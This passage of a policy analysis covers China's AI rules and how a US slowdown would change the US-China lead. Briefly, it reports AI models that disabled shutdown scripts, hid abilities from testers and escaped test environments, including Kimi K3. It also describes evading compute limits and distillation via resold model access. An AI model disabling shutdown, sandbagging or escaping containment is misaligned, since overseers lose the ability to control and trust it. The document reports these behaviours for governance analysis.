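The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the Chinese internet. It has regulated AI one kind of product at a time, beginning with the software that chooses what people see in their feeds.

| Rules | In force | What they mainly require |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Filing of algorithms that could sway public opinion |
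| Synthetic media | 2023 | Labels on generated or altered images, audio and video |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Lawful training data and output; a security assessment and filing for public chatbots |
| Labelling | September 2025 | A visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Heavier fines for security failures, plus a general clause on AI |
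| Human-like AI services | July 2026 | Protection of users, especially children, from artificial companions |

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) matter most to developers of frontier models. Seven agencies issued them, according to the English translation in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or spreads false information. If they find illegal output, they must stop it, correct the model and report it. Inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works. Officials can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

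The CAC has started to punish well-known companies. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that it sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the labelling rules. Most enforcement concerns content and missing filings, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese law-firm review of 2025. In Shanghai, platforms had removed more than 820,000 illegal posts and other items and taken down over 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. These measures affected apps and their users, not the training of large models.

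The amended Cybersecurity Law changed less for AI than its rank as a national law suggests. Its new clause on AI created no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23* by Concordia AI, an AI safety research group with offices in Beijing and Singapore. The fines matter more. Mondaq's *Revisions To Cybersecurity Law Completed, Maximum Penalty Cap Reaches RMB 10 Million* puts the maximum at 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for a company and 1 million yuan for the person responsible. Regulators can now fine a first offender immediately, whereas before they could only issue a warning.

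The rules on human-like services cover chatbots that act as friends or partners. The December 2025 draft would have made providers remind users to take a break after two hours and look for signs of addiction, according to Baker Botts' *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (2026). It also required a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the CAC softened several requirements but strengthened protections for children. Providers may not offer virtual partners to minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent.

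China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft to the legislature in 2024, according to Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). In its 2025 plan, it mentioned only promoting "legislative work for AI development", but in its 2026 plan it promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, the South China Morning Post reported. The legislature has promised less. Its chairman, Zhao Leji, said in March 2026 that it would step up research on AI legislation, but he did not list an AI law among those it would write that year (MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026)).

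Scholars have drafted at least three model laws on AI, none of which has legal force. One from 2024 would require a licence for AI activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. A government could put the training of very powerful models on such a list.

### What a company does before a public launch

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures requires a security assessment and a filing with the CAC for AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. This covers a general-purpose chatbot but probably not a tool that only finds faults in machine parts. The procedure is formally a filing, but The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls it a licensing regime, which is closer to how it works.

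The assessment follows *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since November 2025. The start-up first checks its training data. Before collecting from a website or data supplier, it takes a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection, it samples each source again and then filters the remaining data. It must also record where the data came from and get people's consent to use their personal information.

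During training, the start-up has to treat safety as one of the main measures of the quality of the model's answers. It can do this by fine-tuning the model on safe answers that trained staff have written or labelled and other staff have checked.

Next it assembles the material for testing the model. It needs a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, updated every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated every month. It also needs 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must answer. The pass marks are as follows:

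| What the company checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96 percent clean |
| Training data, by software | 10 percent of the data | 98 percent clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | 95 percent refused |

The question counts in the last two rows and the 95 percent threshold come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, and are less certain than the rest. If they are right, a model can still pass after giving 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and answering 15 of the 300 forbidden questions.

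An acceptable answer avoids all 31 risks on the standard's list. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, which apply to sensitive fields like medicine, are inaccurate answers and useless answers. The list does not name biological weapons, hacking or loss of control over the model, though a catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit would cover some requests for help with an attack.

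A chatbot that refused to talk about China at all would fail, because it must answer questions about the country's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary martyrs, among other subjects. The chief executive who joked in 2023 that Chinese chatbots could not count to ten was describing this kind of excessive refusal, which regulators now require developers to fix.

After the launch, the company has to monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and assess the model again after any important update. The standard is only recommended, as the "T" in GB/T 45654 indicates, but the CAC uses it to judge filings, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, so companies have little choice but to follow it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, is unsure whether regulators can enforce its stricter parts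 when competition is fierce and developers update their models so quickly. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax all helped draft it, and they are unlikely to have agreed to tests they expected to fail.

### Research without a public service

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutions that develop and use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The law firm Han Kun (2023) read this as exempting research and internal applications, a change from the draft. So a Chinese company may train a model of any size, test it, and use it to write code for its successor without filing anything under the Measures. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, so the Measures would not cover it.

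In practice the exemption is narrower for a company that plans to launch its model later. At launch it will have to show that it sampled and filtered its training data, and it can't easily remove forbidden material from a model that has already learned it. A sensible developer therefore follows the data rules from the start. These rules affect what a model learns, but not how much computing power it takes to train or how capable it becomes.

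These rules do not clearly cover open-weight models. The Interim Measures cover services that a provider offers through a programming interface "and other means", but do not mention publishing a model's parameters for others to run. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may introduce graded rules for them.

One set of rules does reach into research. In August 2025, according to Mondaq, the industry ministry and other agencies published draft measures on AI ethics. The draft would require an ethics committee, and then outside experts, to review projects that develop highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems that merge people with machines, or systems for guiding public opinion. Concordia AI reports that regulations on ethics review have since come out. A strict committee could use these powers to hold up dangerous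 work on AI agents. But the review covers ethics, bias and reliability, and the draft sets no capability level at which work must stop.

Chinese regulators have proposed a compute threshold only for exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 23 AI technologies whose export they would ban or license. A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or met a test of world leadership, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The core technology includes parameters, source code and training methods.

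A company could exceed both numerical limits inside China without a licence, because the rule applies only when the technology leaves the country. Selling access to a model over the internet does not count as exporting it, and the commerce ministry promises near-automatic licences for open-source releases (etnet's *中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術* (2026)). The rule's exact scope was still unsettled on 20 November, five days after the comment period ended, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

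China's first binding rule on loss of control may concern AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy requires developers to improve how they detect, block and reverse improper behaviour by their agents. China has also begun to draft a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, says would be the world's first. Until the standard is finished, it is unclear whether it will restrict what developers build or only how they supervise their agents.

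### The voluntary frameworks

China's detailed official discussion of frontier risks is in a non-binding document. In September 2026 the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, its third version in three years, under the CAC's guidance. The committee warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself recursively, and that its speed and direction may exceed what people can foresee and control. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities from testers, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to get a better score.

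This shows that Chinese regulators know about the risks that worry Amodei but respond differently. The framework recommends monitoring, early warning, emergency plans and supervised trials of new technology in which developers have room to make mistakes. It makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing risk the starting point and goal of governance. A foreign ministry spokesman described the document as a set of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

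Chinese companies have also made voluntary safety commitments, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* covered in early 2025. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, plays a central part in them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT's ranking of risks gave loss of control a medium to low priority, and that most of the coding models CAICT tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse.

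Some developers have become more careful since then. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's offensive hacking. Moonshot had reason to do so, because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August. When Concordia AI monitored frontier models in early 2026, it found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

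These commitments resemble the safety policies that American companies wrote before any law required them. A developer that promises to test for dangerous capabilities may well do so, but it can also drop the promise when a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Whether the rules have slowed development

The rules looked much more threatening in the April 2023 draft, which appears in AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*. It would have made developers vouch for the accuracy of their training data and given them three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a forbidden answer. Under the final version, issued in July, developers only had to take "effective measures" to improve the data's accuracy, and the retraining deadline was gone. The final version also exempted research, directed officials to be "tolerant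 and cautious", and promised shared computing resources and more public data.

The State Council's planned AI law did not appear in 2024, but TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) added a security assessment of the hardware and software behind a model. It also required providers that built on someone else's model to choose one already on file with the authorities. In practice these rules favoured Chinese models and chips. They may have slowed companies that preferred to build on Meta's Llama, while giving Alibaba and others more customers.

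The direct cost of the tests looks small. Checking 4,000 items by hand at one a minute takes 67 hours, less than two weeks' work for one person. Filtering the whole training set by software takes more computing power, but still very little compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes about six. If a developer screens its data with a classifier of 100 million parameters before training a model with 37 billion active parameters, the size of DeepSeek's R1, then:

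screening ÷ training = (2 × 0.1 billion) ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 0.0009

Screening would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of computing. That estimate excludes the staff who write the questions and label examples, and any useful data that the filters discard. Chinese laboratories still pre-train largely on Western web pages, although the 5 percent limit could in theory exclude a lot of Western news and discussion. Either the limit excludes less than it seems to, or the laboratories do not apply it strictly.

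Waiting for the regulator may cost a company more, and the Interim Measures set no deadline for the regulator to answer. The wait acts as a release delay, so the company loses sales, but its researchers can still train the next model.

The record since 2023 fits this view. The Chinese lag peaked nine months after the Interim Measures took effect, and the new rules may have contributed to that. The lag then fell by more than half while Beijing added rules on labels, data and AI companions. Between the end of March and the middle of July 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a strong new model. Chinese developers might have moved even faster without the rules, but the rules did not prevent them from catching up to within a few months of the frontier.

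Chinese researchers also don't seem to regard regulation as their main problem. Lawfare quotes two journalists, Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams, who toured Chinese laboratories in May 2026 and heard nearly every AI researcher they spoke to complain about a shortage of advanced computing power. This evidence is useful but imperfect, because researchers in China can safely blame American export controls in front of foreign reporters but may be less willing to blame Chinese censors.

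The export rules could become a heavier burden. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max already have two trillion parameters or more, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. The Straits Times expects the restrictions to hamper such work, because developers want to sell their largest models abroad. If the ministry grants licences as freely as it says, the effect will be small. The newest proposal, which the National Data Administration published in draft on 26 November, is meant to promote AI innovation through better use of data, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

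### The duties of American developers in 2026

Nonzero was right in 2023 that China's rules were stricter than those of the US, and for ordinary chatbots they still are. American companies don't need government approval to launch a chatbot, and no American law requires chatbots to uphold the government's political values.

Chinese and American rules are closer in strictness for the most dangerous models, and on some points American developers have the stricter duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that China proposes for exports. The largest of these developers must publish their safety policies, report serious safety incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. China's Interim Measures exempt such models. Mills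 gives the maximum penalty under SB 53 as $1 million, close to the Chinese maximum for companies.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations on severe risks. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A Chinese developer preparing a filing works through a list of 31 risks that doesn't mention any of these four by name.

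China also has a guideline for reporting incidents. According to Mondaq, providers should report immediately if, for example, a serious breach of socialist values or a large data leak affects more than 10,000 users. But Concordia AI says the guideline mentions frontier risks only briefly.

Neither US nor Chinese law stops a company from training a more powerful model. California's SB 53 makes developers disclose how they handle the dangers of their models, but they don't need anyone's permission to proceed. China in effect requires permission to launch a model publicly, but on different grounds.

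### Whether Beijing could order a slowdown

The Chinese government could stop a public AI launch at short notice. It knows which companies run the large chatbots, can inspect their data and algorithms, and can suspend their services. It can also impose new duties on developers quickly. The export rules are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries announced the rules. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports finding no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list, and suggests that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license.

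Regulators would need different information to stop a training run. The CAC learns about a model when its developer wants to offer it to the public, which may be months after training. The Interim Measures don't require a company to report a large training run in advance or say which data centre it is using. Some Chinese companies train on rented chips in Malaysia and other countries, where Chinese inspectors have no authority, although Beijing could still put pressure on the parent company at home.

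The government can apply such pressure without an AI law. It held back purchases of Nvidia's H200 with an instruction rather than a statute, and it could probably stop the few companies with enough chips for frontier training in the same way. How long they would obey is harder to predict, because a secret training run could be worth a great deal to a company that expected its competitors to cheat.

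Beijing has not yet used its AI rules to make developers give up capability. It relaxed the Interim Measures and the companion rules before they took effect, and it wrote wide exceptions into the export list. These choices reflect its priorities more than the limits of its power, and those priorities could change after a serious accident.

Even if Beijing ordered a halt, its current rules would do little to help Americans check that Chinese companies had obeyed. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires inspectors who see a company's data and algorithms to keep its commercial secrets, and any state secrets, confidential.

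## What would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down

China's rules would not make its developers slow down alongside American ones. If the United States slowed AI development, the gap would depend mainly on chips and on how much Chinese developers could still learn from American models. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the worry about losing ground applies only to rules that slow progress towards powerful systems, such as strong limits on large training runs. Such a slowdown could be a cut in American laboratories' compute, a delay to their releases, a complete halt or a ban on new data centres.

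Nobody has tried any of these on frontier AI, so the calculations below are illustrations. They start from two of IFP's estimates, that America's 16-to-1 advantage in compute gives it a 13-month lead and that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

### American laboratories lose half their compute

ChinaTalk expects the United States to keep most of its lead under limits on compute, because labs that gave up a large share of their chips would lose less ground than one might think.

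If American laboratories lost half their compute and Chinese ones lost none, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to 8, or from four doublings to three. At 3.25 months per doubling, the lead from compute alone would shrink from 13 months to 9.75. This would happen gradually, because existing American models would be as good as before, and Chinese developers would gain ground only as new American models arrived later than they otherwise would have.

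How much of the US lead would remain after distillation depends on whether distillation closes a fixed 6.5 months of the gap or a fixed share of it, which at present would be half.

| American compute (illustration) | Ratio to China's | Lead from compute alone | Lead if distillation is worth 6.5 months | Lead if distillation closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
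| Half | 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | none | 3.25 months |

Distillation would shorten the American lead by a fixed number of months if it helped China the way extra chips would. But this can't hold for large cuts in American compute, because it implies that American laboratories with less than a quarter of their compute would fall behind China purely because China was copying their weaker models. A fixed share of the lead is more believable when the two countries are close, though it is only a convenient rule and nobody has tested it. If American compute were halved, a lead of three to five months seems a fair guess.

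By the same formula, halving American compute would set American progress back by 3.25 months. If distillation shortens China's lag by a fixed number of months, the US lead would shrink by the full 3.25 months. If distillation closes half the gap, the lead would shrink by only 1.6 months, because Chinese developers would slow down too. The setback would happen only once, because progress would return to roughly its old pace if American compute then grew as before. A lasting slowdown would need a limit that kept getting tighter.

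The American lead would be smaller if the ratio that matters is the one between individual laboratories. According to the formula, halving Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 would cut the lead from about six months to 2.6. If China pooled its chips in one national project, as the AI Futures Project once imagined, the leading American company would start with at most twice as much compute as its rival. Halving that ratio would leave the two level or put China about a month ahead.

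### Published designs for pacing

Parrack's design for pacing addresses this danger by tying the American limit to what China does. He estimates that when two laboratories have equally capable models, the one with 3.5 times as much compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split their work perfectly into parallel parts. That speedup is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same square-root rule, an American laboratory that started with this advantage and gave up half its compute would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. It could give up about 70 percent before the two were equal.

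Parrack suggests capping American spending on AI research and development at, for example, twice China's, and using the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI. Parrack therefore thinks protecting the multiyear lead in compute matters more than protecting a few months' lead in models. The plan requires a reasonable estimate of how much compute China uses for research, which Chinese companies have strong reasons to hide.

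He adds that pacing might not slow development much anyway, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. That is plausible, but a slower laboratory could have accidents too.

The AI Futures Project set out four options in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for improving models. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, so that any company using that share for capabilities research would help its competitors. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on improving models.

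This limit is much harsher than a halving. If a laboratory now spends half its compute on research and development, cutting that share to an effective 10 percent is a fivefold reduction, which would set the laboratory back 7.5 months by IFP's conversion. That would more than erase the present lead if Chinese developers don't slow down at all, but about 2.7 months would remain if distillation closes half the gap. The group would adjust the percentages as it measured the effect on capabilities.

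Its third option would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then get new models before their developers could use them for research. Chinese developers might also get them that early, since they can often access American models through resellers. Their own best models also match American ones released about six months ago. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have better AI help with its research than an American one, although it would still have far fewer chips for experiments.

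The fourth option limits risk and leaves the pace to the companies. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover and keep it below about 1 percent a month. In the group's worked example, the chance of takeover is 75 percent with racing at full speed and about 40 percent if America uses its lead carefully while staying ahead of China. The group chose these numbers as an illustration, but they show how much risk it thinks would remain even if America used its lead well.

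In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts pacing into three types and wants governments to use them in sequence. Input limits restrict resources such as compute, safety gates require a company to meet a standard before it develops a model further, and speed limits allow only so much progress at a time. He warns that input limits are fairly easy to game. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside company could buy computing time as a customer, use it to generate training data and send the data back. Such cheating would preserve the US lead over China because the limit would fail to slow US development.

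The three types also differ in how predictably they would affect the gap and how easily they could be loosened. The effect of a compute limit can be roughly calculated. A safety gate might hold a laboratory up for a week or a year, depending on how long the laboratory takes to solve a problem that nobody has solved before. A speed limit is the easiest to loosen if China gets close, provided someone can measure progress inside the laboratories.

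### Releases come six months later

A release delay creates two different gaps. The true gap is between the best models that each country has finished, and the public gap is between the best that customers can use. If American laboratories held every model for six extra months and Chinese ones released theirs at once, then:

public gap = true gap − 6 months

ChinaTalk expects a delay in releasing American models to sustain the true gap and perhaps widen it. If learning from these models saves China about six months, and American laboratories wait six months longer to release them, Chinese developers would go roughly six months without new ones to learn from.

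| Effect on Chinese developers (illustration) | True gap | Public gap |
|---|---|---|
| They do not slow down | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| They lose three months of progress | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| They lose six months of progress | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

In the middle row, distillation closes half the gap between Chinese developers and the best model on sale. Without distillation, Chinese developers would be 13 months behind the true frontier. The newest model they could copy would be six months behind the frontier, so they would trail that model by seven months. Distillation would make up 3.5 of those seven months, leaving them 9.5 months behind the frontier. A loss of six full months is less likely, since Chinese developers have other ways to learn.

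A delay also blocks copying more reliably than Anthropic and OpenAI's safeguards. ChinaTalk mentions a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, some of which also sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. It also cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Models trained on these reconstructions improved dramatically. Neither method works on a model that nobody outside the laboratory can query. The protection would weaken if a company gave early access to many chosen customers.

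ChinaTalk suggests pairing a delay with limits on inputs. Under the half-the-distance rule, halving American compute and delaying releases by six months would produce a true gap of about 7.9 months, slightly larger than today's, and a public gap of just under two months. If that is even roughly right, the United States could slow down somewhat without losing any of its lead at the frontier. But the result depends heavily on the rule. If China did not slow down at all, the true gap would be 3.25 months and the best models on the market would be Chinese.

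Still, *America First* notes that slower publication need not mean much slower progress inside the laboratories. A company could use an unreleased model to build the next one. A small gap between public models would also hurt defenders against hacking. If Chinese developers did not slow down, a six-month delay in release would cut the defenders' head start from about half a year to two weeks, unless defenders got the American model early, as some organisations did with Claude Mythos Preview.

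American companies would lose sales while they waited, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of this money would go to Chinese ones.

### A halt that only America observes

If the United States halted AI development completely, its lead would last until Chinese developers reached the level at which it had stopped. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up after a US halt.

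ChinaTalk's two estimates of the lag lead to a similar figure. At their present speed, Chinese developers would close a gap of about seven months in seven months. Without learning from American models, they would be 13 to 14 months behind and would need that long to reach today's frontier at the American pace. The actual time would probably fall between the two. Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned from American models and could go on copying those that existed when the halt began, but these would help less as the gap closed. If they covered the first half of a seven-month gap at full speed and the second half at half speed, they would take ten and a half months.

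Forecasts for individual laboratories fit this range. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai to estimate when each would match Claude Mythos Preview, which launched in April 2026. The central estimates were 8.6 months after that launch for Moonshot and 8.8 for Z.ai, and the slower ends of the ranges were 10.6 and 12.5 months. These forecasts assume that Chinese developers keep getting new American models to learn from, which a halt would prevent.

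Several things could make the lead last longer than a year:

- American laboratories may be further ahead than their public models suggest. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead for this reason.
- Chinese developers could lose more of their chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, who expects measures against distillation to affect interim updates first and limits on remote computing to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.
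- Some Chinese start-ups could run out of money. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and have to keep releasing models to raise funds.

The American lead would end sooner if China pooled its chips, stole an American model or were allowed to buy the chips that American developers no longer needed. The way the US government enforced the halt could also help China. If companies had to use all their compute to serve customers, access to their best existing models would probably become cheaper and more plentiful, including for Chinese developers who train their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation.

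The United States could resume development before China caught up, and the AI Futures Project says it could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. Both can be right, because a halt would use up the US lead in models but preserve its lead in compute, as long as America kept buying chips. On that view, American industry would pull ahead again after restarting.

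But restarting takes time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a training run takes three months, so a country with a year's lead would have to resume after about nine months to avoid falling behind. It would also have to notice how close China was. ChinaTalk says there is evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush to release their models, which makes this easier, but they might stop during an American halt.

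### A ban on new American data centres

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* lists data-centre moratoriums among the commonly discussed tools, along with token taxes and six-month pauses on training. A moratorium on new data centres would leave every existing one running, so the lead would shrink only as Chinese compute grew. If American compute stayed constant and China's doubled every year, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would fall from 16 to 8 after one year, and the lead from compute alone would be 9.75 months. After two years, the ratio would be 4 and the lead 6.5 months.

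That assumes the chips meant for new American data centres disappear. Astral Codex Ten reports that IFP projected America would add ten times as much compute as China in 2026, even if smuggling continued. A lot of chips would therefore have to go elsewhere.

American companies could put the chips in data centres abroad, where the November rule on remote access treats American companies more leniently than others. If most of the chips went to American-owned sites in friendly countries, the ban would not slow frontier AI development or American companies very much. It would mainly put the computers under other governments' jurisdiction, and perhaps under weaker security.

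Nvidia could also try to sell more chips to China, which would be far worse for the lead than the ban itself. If sales brought the American advantage in compute down to 2 to 1, as in the estimate Astral Codex Ten cites, the lead from compute alone would be 3.25 months.

Chinese companies could also rent the displaced chips in other countries. Mint, citing IFP, reports that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. The US government is trying to close both routes. VOA reports that some data centres already serving Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and on 30 November Nvidia said it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. But a consultant told Mint that middlemen might lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

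Enforcement could make up for much of an American slowdown. If China lost a quarter of its compute, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 16 to about 21, and the American lead from compute alone would grow by 1.3 months. If China also lost the fifth of its compute that is smuggled, the ratio would be about 29 and the lead would grow by 2.8 months, almost as much as the 3.25 months America would lose by halving its own compute. Chinese companies would keep many of the chips already smuggled in, so the full gain would take years.

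The Sanders bill would close most of the legal routes, because its export clause covers every country without comparable laws, including allies. Nvidia would then have few places to send its best chips and would presumably make fewer of them. Without that clause, or with generous exceptions to it, a data-centre ban could help China more than a limit on American training would.

### Whether followers slow down near the front

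The four cases depend most on what happens when Chinese developers get close to the frontier. According to Epoch AI, copying methods and training on a leader's outputs mainly help a follower catch up, and only new ideas of its own give it a chance to overtake. The follower's progress should therefore slow as the gap closes. But Epoch AI adds that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, because the follower then needs only one good idea to get ahead.

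The recent record doesn't yet show Chinese laboratories slowing down. The blogger scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI. scaling01 suggests several explanations, including distillation, a lucky period and that catching up may be easier because the leader has shown which direction works. None of these would enable Chinese laboratories to overtake American ones that had stopped advancing.

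Chinese developers reached these speeds while they were still months behind and had a new American model to study every few weeks. The speeds are a reasonable guide to the first few months of an American halt, but a poor one to what would happen once Chinese models had caught up with existing American models.

### Self-improvement on one side only

Recursive self-improvement could turn a small difference in policy into a large difference in capability. Leicht distinguishes strong recursion, in which humans no longer control the pace of progress, from weak recursion, in which AI helps researchers move faster than institutions can respond. He thinks a speed limit would in effect ban the strong kind.

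If both countries automate their research, America should gain more. Epoch AI argues that frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research, so the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. A limit that bound only American laboratories would reverse this. Suppose America is 6.5 months ahead and holds its progress to today's pace while China automates its research:

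time until China draws level = lead ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

If the United States kept its current pace, a Chinese industry moving twice as fast would catch up in six and a half months, and one moving three times as fast would catch up in just over three. The AI Futures Project found that a research force a thousand times larger would speed up progress 25-fold. At 25 times the current American pace, China would catch up in eight days.

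A forecast of eight days is far too pessimistic, because China has a sixteenth of the compute and the experiments would have to wait for chips. Chinese developers would also need a model that could automate research. A limit on automated research would therefore protect the American lead better if it came before anyone had built one. China would then have to develop such a model mostly by itself, whereas if American laboratories had already sold access to one, Chinese developers could use it or copy it.

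Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about how early the United States should slow down. Their median forecasts for AI that fully automates software engineering range from 2027 to 2030, and all of them would slow development aggressively by then. Some would start now, while others think that would do little good because time gained late in the speed-up, when researchers have better models to study and to help them, is more valuable. This favors keeping some of the lead in reserve, though a government that waits for the perfect moment may face disagreement about when it has arrived.

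### Stolen weights

If a thief gave China the parameters of the best American model, China's lag would fall to zero that day. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take most of it overnight, and he cites RAND's view that the laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a state.

How long the damage from a theft lasted would depend on whether American companies were still advancing. In the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, China steals both secret methods and finished models, yet it stays three to six months behind until 2028 because American companies have more compute and keep pulling ahead. With half their compute, they would rebuild their lead more slowly. During a complete halt they could not rebuild it at all, so one successful theft would end a lead that was supposed to last a year.

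The risk of theft is also a reason to slow down. Suppose AI labs needed a year to become secure and a spy stole a model on the last day. The stolen model would be a year more advanced than today's if the United States had raced, but only six months more advanced if it had moved at half speed. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks that slowing down while hurrying to improve security could give the United States a larger lead by the time AI surpasses human ability. This works only if companies use the time to improve security, and a rule that only cut their compute would not make them do so.

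A release delay would also give Chinese developers more to gain from stealing new models, because they could no longer learn from those models by querying them.

### Researchers and money that might leave

A long slowdown might also drive people and investment abroad. The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States already fell by 80 percent in 2025, according to SAN, and China is working to bring Chinese-born researchers home. Lower pay in China would discourage junior researchers less than the eightfold difference that Qian gives for laboratories in general suggests. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices.

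Access to computing power keeps many AI researchers in the United States for now. A Shanghai investor told Mint that talent might follow computing power out of China as the new controls take effect. A US halt to frontier training would weaken that pull, because researchers in the United States could no longer use its plentiful chips to train frontier models. They would still be allowed to train them in China, though they would have few chips to do it with.

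Companies could move to a third country more easily than to China. A frontier laboratory in Canada or the Gulf would escape a purely domestic American limit without coming under Beijing's control. Washington could prevent much of this by attaching the same limit to exported chips, which any such laboratory would need. A six-month pause would hardly be worth moving for. Companies would be more likely to move if a halt had no end date, because researchers and investors would then be deciding where frontier AI would be built for years to come.

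## Whether Beijing would slow down too

An American halt would give China about a year to stop too, negotiate or overtake the US. Chinese officials often ask for coordination on AI risks, but they have not publicly offered to train weaker models or use less compute, and none of their published agreements with Washington obliges them to. If America stopped alone, China would most likely carry on. It might accept a joint halt, but probably only if its leaders came to fear the technology more than they seem to now.

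### Officials, state media and scientists

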